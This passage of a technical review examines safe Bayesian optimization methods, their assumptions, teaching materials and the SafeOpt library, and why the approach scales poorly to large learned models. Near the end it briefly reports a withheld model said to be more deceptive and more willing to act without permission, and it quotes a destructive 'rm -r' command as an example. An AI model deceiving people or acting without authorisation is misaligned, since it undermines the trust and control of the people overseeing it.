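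Because v cannot rise once it reaches 1, it never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). Since v is a running total of violations minus the target, this bound also limits the number of violations. Zhang and colleagues choose a so that a run of T trials has at most αT violations, here 10 out of 100. The argument requires a to be positive, which in this example means that αT must exceed 1.1, so it cannot guarantee a run with no violations.

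After a long run without violations, the method becomes less cautious, so it tends to use up the violations it is allowed. It also counts a slight violation and a disastrous one equally. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a company wants to limit how many candidate molecules turn out to have side effects. For a drone, α = 0.1 would permit three crashes in 30 flights. A second version, for noisy constraint measurements, keeps the violation rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the user knows a limit on how often large noise values occur.

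### The Lipschitz constant on a test car

The Lipschitz constant limits how sensitive the system is to a change of setting. Menn and colleagues used this physical meaning when they tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra. They extended LoSBO to several constraints and scaled each controller gain to run from 0 to 1.

On each lap of a test track, the car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On a straight driven at about 55 kilometres per hour, the software then simulated a sudden 1-metre displacement, as a gust of wind might cause. The car's yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, had to stay below 0.2 radians per second while it recovered. The first run used Lipschitz constants of 4 for the path error and 1.5 for the yaw rate. With these values, the method assumes that changing the gain by a tenth of its range alters the largest path error by at most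 0.4 metres and the largest yaw rate by at most 0.15 radians per second. An engineer can judge whether that is plausible.

In simulation they had estimated the constants from a grid of points and their knowledge of the controller. For the car they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation. The first run tuned one gain over 15 trials and improved the score by 70 percent. A second run tuned three gains over 13 trials, with the path-error constant raised to 10, and improved the score by 28 percent from its own starting point. Neither run violated a constraint.

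As in LoSBO, refitting the kernel cannot make a trial unsafe, but it didn't reliably improve the search, and in simulation it made the final results more variable. Keeping the GP out of the safety decision also helped because the car could not stop after every lap to wait for a new setting. The optimizer chose the next setting while the current one was still being tested, using the GP's prediction in place of the missing result, but it based the safe set only on completed measurements.

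These results show that the method is workable, but they are weaker evidence that the constants were right. SafeOpt-MC had no violations in the simulations either, so those tests could not show a safety advantage for the Lipschitz rule. A grid also tends to underestimate the constant. If a constraint falls by 1 within a strip 0.05 wide, two grid points 0.1 apart on either side of the strip give a slope of 10, although the slope inside the strip is 20. On the real machine, an experimenter can measure a slope only by trying two settings, and both have to be safe already. The steepest slope in the safe region may be somewhere the search has not yet reached.

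Still, the assumption is less demanding than it first appears, because on a continuous range the limit has to hold only where the constraint is satisfied. The function must use up its whole safety margin before it becomes unsafe, so a sudden change beyond the boundary makes no difference. Readings can also show that L or the noise limit E is too small, because two readings taken a distance d apart can differ by at most L · d + 2E if L and E are large enough. For the path error in the first run, with the noise limit of 0.1 from the simulations, readings at settings 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.6 metres. Passing this check does not prove that L is large enough.

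L can also be derived from the kernel. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* uses a 2019 result by Lederer and colleagues that gives a Lipschitz constant valid with a chosen probability for a function drawn from the GP. For a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and lengthscale 1, on a range of length 1, the 99 percent value is about 38, although the slope at any given point has a standard deviation of only 1. With this constant, a margin of 1 would certify only inputs within 0.026. If the lengthscale is too long, the constant will be too small.

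### Bounded noise, sub-Gaussian noise and heavy tails

Noise can make an unsafe setting look safe, so the guarantees require it to be either bounded by a known value E or sub-Gaussian. The exact condition for sub-Gaussian noise is

E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s,

where ε is the noise, E[·] is an average over the noise, and R is known. Noise with heavy tails, in which large errors are more common than this allows, breaks the condition. A Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal one near zero, but it exceeds 4 in size about 0.25 percent of the time, compared with 0.006 percent for a standard normal variable. Over 100 readings, the chance of at least one such error is 22 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

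A single reading with an error larger than the noise limit E can be enough to cause a violation. Suppose LoSBO uses L = 5, E = 0.1 and a threshold of 0, and a setting with a true score of 0.3 gives a reading of 1.1. The algorithm certifies everything within 0.2 of that setting, although the true score justifies only 0.06. It never removes these settings from the safe set, so later readings cannot correct the mistake. Menn and colleagues had a related problem on the car when faults in the communication protocol transmitted some false measurements, which affected the search. The run stayed safe, which they count as a sign of robustness, but the guarantee does not cover such a run because an arbitrary false value can exceed any noise limit.

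*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a noise model that a computer can sample. Before each round, the algorithm draws many noise values from the model and uses the largest as its noise limit. The number of draws has to grow slowly over the rounds to give confidence 1 − κ that, in every round, real noise exceeds the limit with probability at most ν. With one function, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the algorithm needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th. The modelled noise can have heavy tails or vary with the setting. Varying noise matters for controllers because some settings give much noisier results than others.

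The multiplier is then approximately

B + ‖ε̄‖ / √λ,

where ‖ε̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared noise limits so far and λ is the noise variance in the GP formulas. B is still the RKHS norm, assumed known.

This multiplier becomes large when the noise is substantial. For normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, B = 1 and λ = 0.01, it reaches nearly 30 after 100 rounds, compared with 5.4 for the determinant form with γ = 5. In the paper's test with sub-Gaussian noise, the new method performed about as well as standard ones, but the noise never exceeded 0.001 and added only about 0.1 to the multiplier. If the noise limits stay roughly constant, the multiplier grows like √t, and the bound on the length of the search may never take effect. The paper leaves the growth rate open.

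The heavy-tailed test is also hard to interpret because the standard method's R was much too small. It was set to 0.00001, while the real noise at a setting of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1. An error that large would make the intervals too narrow whatever the shape of the tails, so the tails may not be why the standard method violated the threshold and the new one did not. The other main test, on a simulated robot arm, used normal noise and had no violations in 200 rounds.

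The sampling argument limits the chance of excessive noise in each round separately. With ν = 0.1, the chance that noise stays within its limits in every one of 30 rounds could be as low as 4 percent. The intervals require only that the total squared noise stay below its limit, which is much more likely, but it still isn't obvious that the per-round result supports the paper's claim of safety over the whole run with probability 1 − ν.

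The noise assumption is the easiest to investigate safely, because the experimenter can repeat the seed setting as often as necessary. These repeats measure the noise only at the seed, and even there a few dozen readings give little information about very rare errors.

### Who supplies the safe seed

The safe starting point usually comes from whoever ran the system before the search. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, tuned an electric drive that positions a rotating axis. They found it easy to obtain safe settings by designing cautious controllers for a very simple physical model. In medicine there may be no such model, and a treatment's safety in earlier patients is only indirect evidence that it is safe for a new patient.

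If a seed is unsafe, the first trial can violate the constraint whatever the multiplier. Even the conformal method depends on the seeds, because it returns to them whenever it has too many violations.

A seed that is safe but poor requires more trials and can prevent the search from starting. In the simulated car, the yaw-rate limit was 0.2 radians per second and the noise limit was 0.1, so the starting controller had to show a yaw rate below 0.1 before the algorithm could certify any other setting. To keep the starting problem small, Menn and colleagues tuned one gain first, then used a safe result from that run to start the search over three gains. A seed in the wrong safe region is a more serious problem, because leaving that region requires a method with a backup policy, such as GoSafe.

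### When the system drifts

SafeOpt gives a reading the same weight no matter how old it is. Motors wear, loads change and patients recover, so a setting that was safe last month may be unsafe today. Versions that never reclassify a setting once they have certified it as safe are particularly vulnerable to such changes.

König and colleagues adapted GoOSE to changing conditions, such as the current load, by adding a task parameter τ that describes them. This parameter plays the same role as the context variables in SafeOpt-MC, but in the adapted method the search continues for as long as the machine runs. When no other setting looks sufficiently better, the machine uses the best one known for the current conditions.

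Certificates expire because a reading counts for less as conditions change. Suppose τ is the number of trials so far and the kernel for τ is squared exponential with a lengthscale of 50 trials. With a noise variance of 0.01, a multiplier of 2 and a threshold of 0, a reading of 1.0 certifies its own setting as long as the kernel value is at least 0.90. The experimenter therefore needs a newer reading after about 23 trials. The seeds must not expire, because the search would then have nowhere to return to, so König and colleagues assume at least one safe seed for every possible task. The method also depends on an accurate τ. If a bearing wears faster than τ indicates, the GP will keep relying on readings that no longer apply.

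In ten simulated runs under constant conditions, their method reached the same tracking error as an optimizer that may violate constraints while it searches. Their method took 35.5 trials on average, compared with 18 for the other optimizer, and had no violations, compared with five. They also report that it adapted successfully to several disturbances in simulation and on the real drive. But they consider the Lipschitz constant unknown in practice and use a constant multiplier of 3, so the evidence for safety is experimental. They replace the Lipschitz constant with an estimated slope when choosing where to explore. An error in that estimate can only waste trials, because the safe set depends only on the GP's confidence limits.

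The table sets out what a user could offer in support of each assumption, with the norm bound included for comparison.

| Assumption | Evidence a user could offer | Consequence of error | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and lengthscale | Data from similar machines | Too long: overconfidence away from the data, so unsafe settings pass | Use the shortest plausible lengthscale for the uncertainty, as Capone and colleagues do; if some violations are tolerable, the conformal method of Zhang and colleagues |
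| Norm bound | A dense, accurate simulation at best | Too low: unsafe trials. Too high: the search may never start | LoSBO, which does not need the bound for safety |
| Lipschitz constant | Physical limits on sensitivity; slopes in simulation | Too low: certified steps are too long. Too high: the search stalls | A cautious value, checked against every pair of readings |
| Noise | Sensor specifications; repeated readings at the seed | One large error can certify an unsafe setting | A generous limit, or sampling from a noise model if a realistic one exists |
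| Safe seed | A controller already in use; a cautious design from a simple model | Unsafe seed: the first trial may do harm. Poor seed: little or no expansion | Repeated checks of the seed; tuning in stages, as Menn and colleagues did |
| No drift | Wear and load records; regular returns to the seed | Old readings certify settings that have become unsafe | A measured task parameter with a safe seed for every task, as in the work of König and colleagues |

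## How theses, lecture notes and software teach the method

Theses, lecture notes and software that teach SafeOpt differ in how fully they state its assumptions. A doctoral thesis has room to spell out every assumption, a lecture slide has room only for a phrase, and a software library can replace an assumption with a default value that the user never looks at. Most of these sources don't explain how to obtain the norm bound B.

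### Berkenkamp's thesis

Berkenkamp's thesis is the most complete of these texts. Its second chapter starts with control theory, but readers who only want to learn SafeOpt can skip most of that. The relevant parts are the sections on uncertainty, bandits and safe Bayesian optimization, and the third chapter up to the drone experiments, about 28 pages in total. An appendix adds ten pages of proofs. Readers need some probability theory and linear algebra.

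Berkenkamp begins with what a safety proof needs from a model, before he chooses one. He calls a model well-calibrated if there are multipliers βₙ for which

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙ · σₙ(x)

holds for all inputs and all rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ. He then shows that either the Bayesian or the frequentist assumption about f can provide such a model. This order helps because the safety proof uses only the definition. A student can follow the proof first and decide afterwards whether to believe either assumption.

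The third chapter uses the frequentist assumption, with the multiplier

βₙ = B + 4σ √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the scale of the noise and I is the information gain from the measurements so far. A computer can work out I from the kernel and the measured inputs, so the user has to supply only B, σ and δ. Berkenkamp states B as a hypothesis, but he doesn't explain how to find it, either in the theory or in his advice on choosing a kernel. His pseudocode lists four inputs: the candidates, the GP prior, the Lipschitz constant and the seed set. B and δ are missing from the list because they are hidden inside βₙ, and a student who programs the algorithm from the pseudocode can easily overlook them.

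He gives more help with the kernel. For the drone, he uses a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and explains what each parameter means. For example, a prior variance of κ² means that the score at a given setting lies between −κ and κ with probability 0.68. He fixes these parameters before the experiments because fitting them to data collected during the search can give poor results.

In a separate section, Berkenkamp lists the changes he made for real experiments. He drops the Lipschitz constant, certifies settings from the GP intervals alone, and suggests replacing βₙ with a constant. He acknowledges that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure in each iteration under the Bayesian reading, but not over the whole run. The layout can still mislead, because shortly before this advice he proves that the algorithm remains safe without a Lipschitz constant, and that proof needs the full βₙ. The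 figure that illustrates the algorithm also uses intervals of two standard deviations, so a student may come to think of them as the normal case.

In his thesis, Berkenkamp considers a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues later based LoSBO on the opposite view. A student who reads only the thesis would not know that this is disputed.

### Formulas to check before using them

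The notation changes from text to text, and the multiplier is the most dangerous case.

| | 2015 paper | Thesis, third chapter | Krause's slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | x | θ | x or θ |
| Goal | f | J | f |
| Safety rule | f(x) ≥ h | cᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 | g ≥ 0 |
| Factor on the standard deviation | √β | β in the lemma, √β in the algorithm | β |

The thesis mixes two conventions for βₙ. The lemma proves that intervals of ±βₙσₙ are valid, but the algorithm uses ±√βₙ · σₙ with the same βₙ. With B = 1, σ = 1, 5 units of information and δ = 0.01, βₙ is 14.0 and its square root is 3.7. A student who uses the lemma's βₙ in the algorithm therefore gets intervals about a quarter as wide as the lemma requires. The main theorem contains βₙ², which fits the lemma, so the square root in the algorithm is probably left over from the 2015 notation.

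A second slip is in the pseudocode's condition for expanders. For each safe setting, the algorithm counts how many new settings it could certify as safe after a favourable measurement there. The text defines an expander as a setting whose count is greater than zero, but the pseudocode uses "greater than or equal to zero", which every count satisfies. All safe settings would then be expanders, and the algorithm would always measure the most uncertain one, a rule Berkenkamp himself rejects as inefficient. The slip wastes trials but can't make them unsafe, because it doesn't affect the safe set.

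The noise scale σ also needs care. Berkenkamp defines it through the tail of the noise:

P(|X| > s) ≤ exp(1 − s²/σ²) for all s ≥ 0.

Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 has σ = √2 under this definition, but R = 1 under the previous section's definition. He also uses σ² as the noise variance in the GP formulas, but the 2017 theorem that the lemma is based on sets that variance slightly above 1.

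This matters when the noise is small. With B = 1, δ = 0.01, a prior variance of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lemma's formula gives a multiplier of about 1.2 after one reading. The interval at the measured setting then misses the true score about 10 percent of the time, although the lemma's bound is 1 percent. The determinant form given earlier with the three multipliers avoids the problem because it divides the noise scale by the square root of the variance used in the GP formulas.

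In the 2017 paper on Lyapunov functions, h is the engineer's model and g is its unknown error. The later chapters of the thesis swap the two letters, so g is the known part and h is the unknown part.

### Theses with other starting points

Sui's thesis (2017), *Online Learning for the Control of Human Standing via Spinal Cord Stimulation*, approaches the subject from medicine. It starts with decisions whose rewards are random and initially unknown, and with the need to balance trying new strategies against using the best one so far. Sui finds this trade-off in several problems of clinical neural engineering, including brain-computer interfaces. The thesis suits readers who want to know what kind of problem the method was for. Joel Burdick, his adviser at Caltech, and Andreas Krause, whom he names among his mentors, were among his co-authors on the 2015 SafeOpt paper.

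Later doctoral work in Krause's group at ETH Zurich starts with robust control, moves on to the goal-directed methods of the GoOSE family, and finally replaces the smoothness assumption with other kinds of prior knowledge supplied by the user. The resulting framework has its own safety guarantees and works with deep reinforcement learning. A student who finds the norm bound implausible might look there for an alternative.

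### Krause's slides

*Bayesian optimization and Gaussian process bandits*, Krause's slides for a 2019 summer school in Berlin, covers far more than safety. The examples include protein design, news recommendation and the tuning of machine learning models. Krause explains GPs with plots of random functions under different kernels, then briefly outlines why GP-UCB works. SafeOpt comes after about 90 slides, so a student who has followed the lecture already knows most of the ideas it uses.

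The best slide for a beginner shows an unknown function with a safety threshold drawn across it. Krause marks the safe seed, the reachable optimum and the global optimum, so students can see that SafeOpt aims for the reachable optimum and may never find the global one. He also says that Safe-UCB, a simpler method that applies GP-UCB only to certified settings, "gets stuck in local optima". This is harsher than the 2015 experiments support, since Safe-UCB did almost as well as SafeOpt on both sets of recordings.

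Slides have to leave things out, and four of the omissions here matter for safety.

The first concerns the kernel. Krause lists several ways to set its parameters, including prior knowledge and maximising the marginal likelihood, then asks the audience to assume for now that the kernel is given. All the listed ways are reasonable for ordinary Bayesian optimization. But a student who returns to the list for a safe search could choose to maximise the marginal likelihood, and in the two-reading example of the previous section the method would then certify every input as safe.

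Then there are the constants. For a function with squared norm at most B, Krause gives the multiplier as

βₜ = O(2B + γₜ log³ t).

The O notation hides a factor of 300 and the dependence on δ. With B = 1, γ = 5 and t = 10, the expression inside the brackets is 63. A student who takes it literally will use a multiplier of 63, or 7.9 if they remember that the original theorem uses √β. With the same values and δ = 0.01, the theorem's multiplier is about 703. The formula describes how the multiplier grows and should not be used to set its value.

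On the same slide, Krause tells the audience that they "don't need to know the 'true prior'". This is true in that f doesn't have to be a draw from a GP. But f must still belong to the RKHS of the chosen kernel, with a norm below the stated limit, so not every kernel will work.

The fourth omission is the Lipschitz constant. Krause explains certification with a picture in which a setting is safe if its lower confidence limit exceeds the threshold, which is the rule in the 2016 version of the algorithm. The theorem that follows guarantees both safety and finding a near-optimal reachable point, but the second guarantee comes from the version with a Lipschitz constant.

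Krause (2021) begins his Singapore talk, *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, with a shorter account of SafeOpt, then covers Lyapunov functions, predictive control and exploration with neural networks. He repeats the picture of the two optima and mentions the grid problem in high dimensions. His main example, the Swiss Free Electron Laser, makes the safety constraint easy to grasp, because radiation from a badly tuned beam can demagnetise parts of the machine, which the operators must then replace.

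In this talk the multiplier depends on ‖f‖, the true norm of the unknown function, which Krause labels the "complexity" of f. The bound on the number of trials also contains the true norms. A reader could conclude from these formulas that a complex function only takes longer to optimise. The formulas do not show that someone has to enter a number in place of ‖f‖ before the first trial, or that too low a number can make the search unsafe.

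Near the start of a talk in Cardiff, before detailing any algorithm, Candelieri (2018) showed a slide warning that the search may violate the safety threshold or fail to expand the safe region if the model's parameters are badly chosen. He then compared four kernels.

### The Python library

The SafeOpt library is the quickest way to see the algorithm run. It builds on GPy, a package for GP models, and according to its front page, the easiest introduction is through interactive example notebooks. These let a student run a safe search before studying the theory. Users then encounter parts of the theory in the arguments of the main class.

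| What the theory requires | Where it appears in the code | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate settings | `parameter_set` | none |
| Kernel and noise variance | inside `gp`, the GP model | none |
| Safe seeds | data already in `gp` | none |
| Safety thresholds | `fmin` | none |
| Lipschitz constant | `lipschitz` | `None` |
| Norm bound, noise scale and δ | no arguments of their own; `beta` takes their place | 2 |

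With these defaults, SafeOpt runs the version without a Lipschitz constant and with a constant multiplier of 2. The proof of near-optimality doesn't cover this version, and the proof of safety covers it only if 2 is a valid multiplier for the user's problem. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, it was not.

The default multiplier, `beta`, is 2, but it was 3 in an earlier release, documented in SafeOpt's *Safe Bayesian optimization*. For a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a threshold of 0 and a single reading of 1.0, a multiplier of 3 certifies settings up to 0.31 away, and a multiplier of 2 certifies settings up to 0.46 away. The determinant form with B = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 gives a multiplier of 4.7, which certifies settings only up to 0.18 away. A user who upgraded without setting `beta` would have taken first steps about 50% longer, with no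 new evidence about the machine.

The descriptions of the code can also confuse readers. According to the front page, the code implements "an adapted version" of SafeOpt, along with the original 2015 algorithm. According to SafeOpt's *API Documentation*, the main class implements "the exact algorithm". "Exact" distinguishes this class from a second one, `SafeOptSwarm`, which replaces the grid with a particle swarm and relies on heuristics. It means that the program checks every candidate, not that it satisfies the conditions of the theorem.

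To follow the theorem more closely, a user has to fix the kernel in advance, supply a Lipschitz constant, choose B and a noise limit, and calculate the multiplier from them instead of accepting the default. Better software could do all of this except choose B. The library could compute the information gain itself, since it already has the kernel and the measured inputs.

The library also has a function that draws random test functions from a GP. As an exercise, a student can draw a few hundred functions, run the search on each, and count the unsafe trials, then repeat this with the search's lengthscale set to twice the true one. The first count will probably make the method look safer than it is, because the search's intervals work best on average for functions drawn from the same GP that it uses.

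According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code dates from July 2015, and as of January 2025 its last change was in November 2022. A student may therefore need older versions of other packages to run it.

### What "never makes an unsafe decision" means

The safety claim changes between the paper, the slides and the code. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues present safety as a requirement that every sampled value exceed a threshold, while the guarantee they announce is of convergence to the reachable optimum. Their theorem is more precise about safety. If its assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ no trial in the whole run is unsafe.

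In the abstract of his thesis, Berkenkamp writes that his algorithms "remain safe at all times during the learning process". He states only later, in the theorems, that the guarantee is probabilistic. Krause gives the same informal theorem in both sets of slides, and it includes the probability. Under "suitable conditions" on the kernel and the functions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt "never makes an unsafe decision". According to the library's documentation, the algorithm finds parameter combinations "that are safe with high probability".

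Krause's full sentence is correct, but it may mislead a student who remembers only the last five words or misunderstands what δ covers. δ covers the chance that noise misleads the search when all the conditions hold. A wrong assumption is a separate risk, and lowering δ gives little protection against it. In the one-reading example, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the multiplier only from 4.7 to 5.8. If the true norm is 10 and the user assumed 1, the multiplier should be larger by 9.

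The library's phrase has a different problem. In its documentation, "high probability" applies to each setting separately under a GP model, whereas in the theorem it covers the entire run. With a multiplier of 2, a setting whose lower limit lies exactly at the threshold has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe under the model. Thirty independent trials at such settings would include at least one unsafe trial about half the time. Most real trials have more margin, so actual failure rates are much lower.

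The phrase "suitable conditions" could also mislead a student. It includes the known limit on the norm, which practitioners cannot check, but it sounds like a technicality that any reasonable function would satisfy.

### Which text to read, and in what order

The table compares the texts on the points that matter most for someone who intends to use the method.

| | Berkenkamp, thesis | Krause, 2019 slides | Krause, 2021 slides | SafeOpt library |
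|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound stated as a hypothesis? | Yes | For GP-UCB; for SafeOpt only as "suitable conditions" | No; the true norm appears as "complexity" | No |
| Source of B explained? | No | No | No | No |
| Reachable optimum distinguished from the global one? | Yes, with a formal definition | Yes, in a picture | Yes, in a picture | Only as the optimum "within the safe set" |
| Proofs? | Yes, in an appendix | Outline for GP-UCB | No | No |
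| Code? | Link to the library | No | No | Yes |
| Does the code match the theorem? | No, but Berkenkamp lists the changes | – | – | Not with the default settings |

These texts have a common origin, which helps explain why they share the same gap. Krause co-wrote the 2010 analysis of GP-UCB and the 2015 SafeOpt paper, and he was one of Berkenkamp's two advisers. The third chapter of Berkenkamp's thesis extends the 2015 theory and draws on two papers from 2016, which users of the library are asked to cite. The earlier work was mostly meant to show what can be proved once B is known. Fiedler and colleagues, working in another group, made the choice of B a subject in its own right.

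Krause's 2019 slides are a good place for most newcomers to start, because the picture of the two optima and the plots of confidence intervals make the algorithm easy to follow. The 2015 paper comes next, since it treats the simplest case, where one function serves as both the goal and the constraint. The third chapter of Berkenkamp's thesis then adds separate constraints and full proofs. Readers who already know GPs can begin with the 2015 paper, and control engineers may prefer to read the thesis from the start, because it introduces the learning problem in terms of states and controllers. The survey by Kim and colleagues compares different definitions of a safety constraint, so it is more useful for readers choosing between SafeOpt and other methods.

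The library is best used alongside the thesis, with simulated functions whose true values the student can look up. Anyone who plans to connect it to a real machine should first read the paper by Fiedler and colleagues, the only text discussed here that tests what happens when the multiplier is wrong. That paper is also the hardest to appreciate without preparation, because it assumes the reader already knows what the theorem guarantees and which multiplier the code uses in place of the theorem's.

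## Why the method is seldom used on large learned models

The machines in the earlier sections had at most a few dozen settings to tune, and usually fewer than five. A large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights). *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) states that keeping an explicit safe set limits SafeOpt and its relatives to simple policies, such as PID controllers, which have three gains. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also describes safe Bayesian optimization as limited to a few parameters. Both papers are about controlling robots and simulated machines. For language models, most of the explanation has to be inferred from what the method requires.

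### Weights, inputs or settings

Applying SafeOpt to a large model could mean any of three searches. In a search over weights, each candidate is a complete version of the network, and a trial means running it and measuring the harm it does. In a search over inputs or actions, the weights stay fixed, and each candidate is a text to submit or an action for the model to take. In a search over settings, the candidates are values of a few numbers that people choose, such as the learning rate in training or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

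| What SafeOpt needs | Weights | Inputs or actions | A few settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | No | No; texts have no natural coordinates | Yes |
| Few measurements | Yes, since each one tests a whole model | No | Yes |
| A distance that tracks safety | None known | None known | Plausible |
| A numerical safety reading | A failure rate over many tests | A judgement on one text or action | A failure rate over many tests |
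| A safe seed | An earlier model, if its safety is established | Some harmless texts or actions | The current settings |
| A fixed system | Only if the tests and surroundings stay the same | Only until the next update or change of surroundings | Only until the next update |

Only the search over settings resembles the problem SafeOpt was designed for.

### The cost of exact Gaussian processes

The GP formulas contain the inverse of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of measurements. The standard way to compute with this matrix takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, so ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as long. The table below assumes a computer that performs 10¹² operations per second and stores each number in eight bytes.

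| Measurements | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0003 seconds | 8 megabytes |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 80 gigabytes |
| 200,000 | 44 minutes | 320 gigabytes |
| 10 million | about 11 years | 800 terabytes |

If the kernel stays fixed, the program can add the nth reading in about n² operations, but the total over a run still grows with the cube of the number of readings.

This computing time doesn't matter for a drone that makes 30 flights. It would hardly matter in a search over weights either, because testing 100,000 versions of a large model would be impractical. It matters when measurements are plentiful and easy to collect, as when a learner records every step of a robot's movement. As and colleagues describe scaling GPs to high dimensions and large amounts of data as challenging, and they switch to neural networks for tasks with camera images. Approximate GPs are much faster,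 but the safety proof then also needs a bound on the approximation error.

### How little a measurement certifies in many dimensions

Faster computers would remove the cubic cost and allow finer grids, but they would not make each measurement certify more. In the earlier example with a squared exponential kernel and a norm bound of 2, a perfect reading at the seed certifies every setting within 0.47 lengthscales. If the search range is a cube one lengthscale wide with the seed at its centre, the certified share of the cube is:

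| Dimensions | Share certified by one perfect reading |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.14% |
| 20 | about 8 parts in a billion |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁷² |

If a model has a billion weights and a new version changes every weight by the same amount from the seed, that amount can be at most 0.000015 lengthscales. A user could compensate by making the lengthscale grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. But this assumes that no single weight matters much, and if that is false, the GP will be overconfident.

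Large learned models have too many weights for the number of safety measurements available. Even if the safety score were a linear function of a billion weights, it would have a billion unknown coefficients, and each test of the model would give only one noisy equation. Searching along a few chosen directions, as LineBO does, may be enough to find a better version, but it gives no information about the safety of versions in other directions.

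### Similar texts with different consequences

SafeOpt also needs a kernel under which similar inputs are about equally safe, and nobody has a kernel with this property for arbitrary texts. For example, an AI agent that types commands on a computer could run `rm -r tmp/*` to delete the contents of one temporary folder, but adding one space gives `rm -r tmp /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine.

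Suppose the harmless command has a safety score of +1, the destructive one has a score of −1, and the kernel value between them is 0.99. With a norm bound of 2, a noise-free measurement of the harmless command certifies as safe every command whose kernel value with it is above 0.89, including the destructive one. Any function that fits both scores has a norm of at least 14. Raising the bound to 14 prevents the error, but the measurement then certifies only commands with a kernel value above 0.9975, so the agent would have to test almost every command separately.

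A better kernel would treat the two commands as very different. To build one that does this for every command, its designer would already have to know which differences are dangerous, which is most of what the search was meant to find out. Text embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a text's meaning, are the obvious basis for such a kernel. But they tend to place texts on the same subject close together, even though safety can depend on a single word or on what the user has authorised.

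A different problem with measuring distances between weights is that two versions of a network can be far apart and equally safe. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, together with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be rearranged in 1,000! ways without affecting the network's behaviour.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that models can fail to generalise the values they learned in training to new situations, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act. That month, the company withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes press reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Being closely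 related to an earlier model was evidently not enough to show that the new one was as safe.

### Measuring harm in a system that keeps changing

A sensor gives the drone's angular velocity as one number, and an engineer can set a limit on it. Deception and acting without permission are harder to measure. A developer can ask people or another model to score them, but SafeOpt's proof assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, and the errors in these scores may not. A judge that misunderstands a text may give it the same wrong score every time, so repeating the measurement only narrows the GP's confidence interval around the wrong value.

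The threshold is also a problem, because a failure rate of 1 percent may be acceptable for rude answers but intolerable for deleted databases. Adding both kinds of failure into one score hides this difference. Separate constraints help with harms that the developer can list in advance.

Training also breaks the assumption of a fixed system, because every update changes the model. Even when the weights stay fixed, the ecosystem in which people use AI systems is changing very quickly, as OpenAI notes, so a model has to cope with a growing variety of other AIs. An agent's actions can also have effects that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, so a search over actions needs a return requirement like the Mars rover's.

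The table separates what faster computers could fix from what they could not, and what the literature reports from what is inferred.

| Obstacle | Would unlimited computing remove it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic cost of exact GPs | Yes | Arithmetic; As and colleagues report the difficulty |
| Maintaining a safe set over many parameters | Partly | Reported for control policies by As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues |
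| Small certified regions | No | Calculated from the certification rule |
| No suitable kernel for texts or weights | No | Inferred |
| Harm is not one measured number | No | Inferred |
| No safe seed or fixed system | No | Reported for untrained neural networks by As and colleagues; inferred for language models |

### ActSafe: modelling the system instead of the policy

Research on safe exploration has meanwhile moved towards neural networks. Krause's talk abstract, *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, follows the same path, from safe Bayesian optimization to deep reinforcement learning guided by a model's uncertainty, and then to priors learned from related tasks and simulations.

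ActSafe belongs to the middle stage. SafeOpt would use a GP to predict a policy's safety directly from its parameters. ActSafe instead uses a GP to model the system that the policy controls, predicting the next state from the current state and action. The policy's weights are not inputs to the GP, so the policy can be a network with any number of weights.

A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget d. ActSafe considers every model of the system that is consistent with the confidence intervals and calculates Pₙ(π), the highest expected cost of policy π under any of them. Its safe set then grows much like SafeOpt's:

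Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ together with every policy π such that Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d for some π′ in Sₙ₋₁.

The distance D depends on how differently the two policies act in the states they visit, which avoids the problem of comparing their weights. The search first runs the safe policies expected to reveal the most about the system, then switches to collecting reward after a set number of episodes.

Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the budget and the final policy is nearly the best one reachable. The proof relies on assumptions similar to SafeOpt's: a known norm bound for the system, Lipschitz constants for the system and the cost, and a set of policies known to be safe at the start. It also requires normally distributed noise.

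The certification rule is extremely cautious. For example, an episode might have 100 steps that each cost at most 1, with both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. If two policies' actions then differ by only 0.001 at every step, the formula gives D ≈ 100, the most an episode can cost. The bound on the number of episodes also grows with the sixth power of the episode length, which is a factor of 10¹² for 100 steps. The algorithm is difficult to implement in this form when states and actions are continuous, according to As and colleagues. Their practical version checks each policy's worst-case cost directly, without using D.

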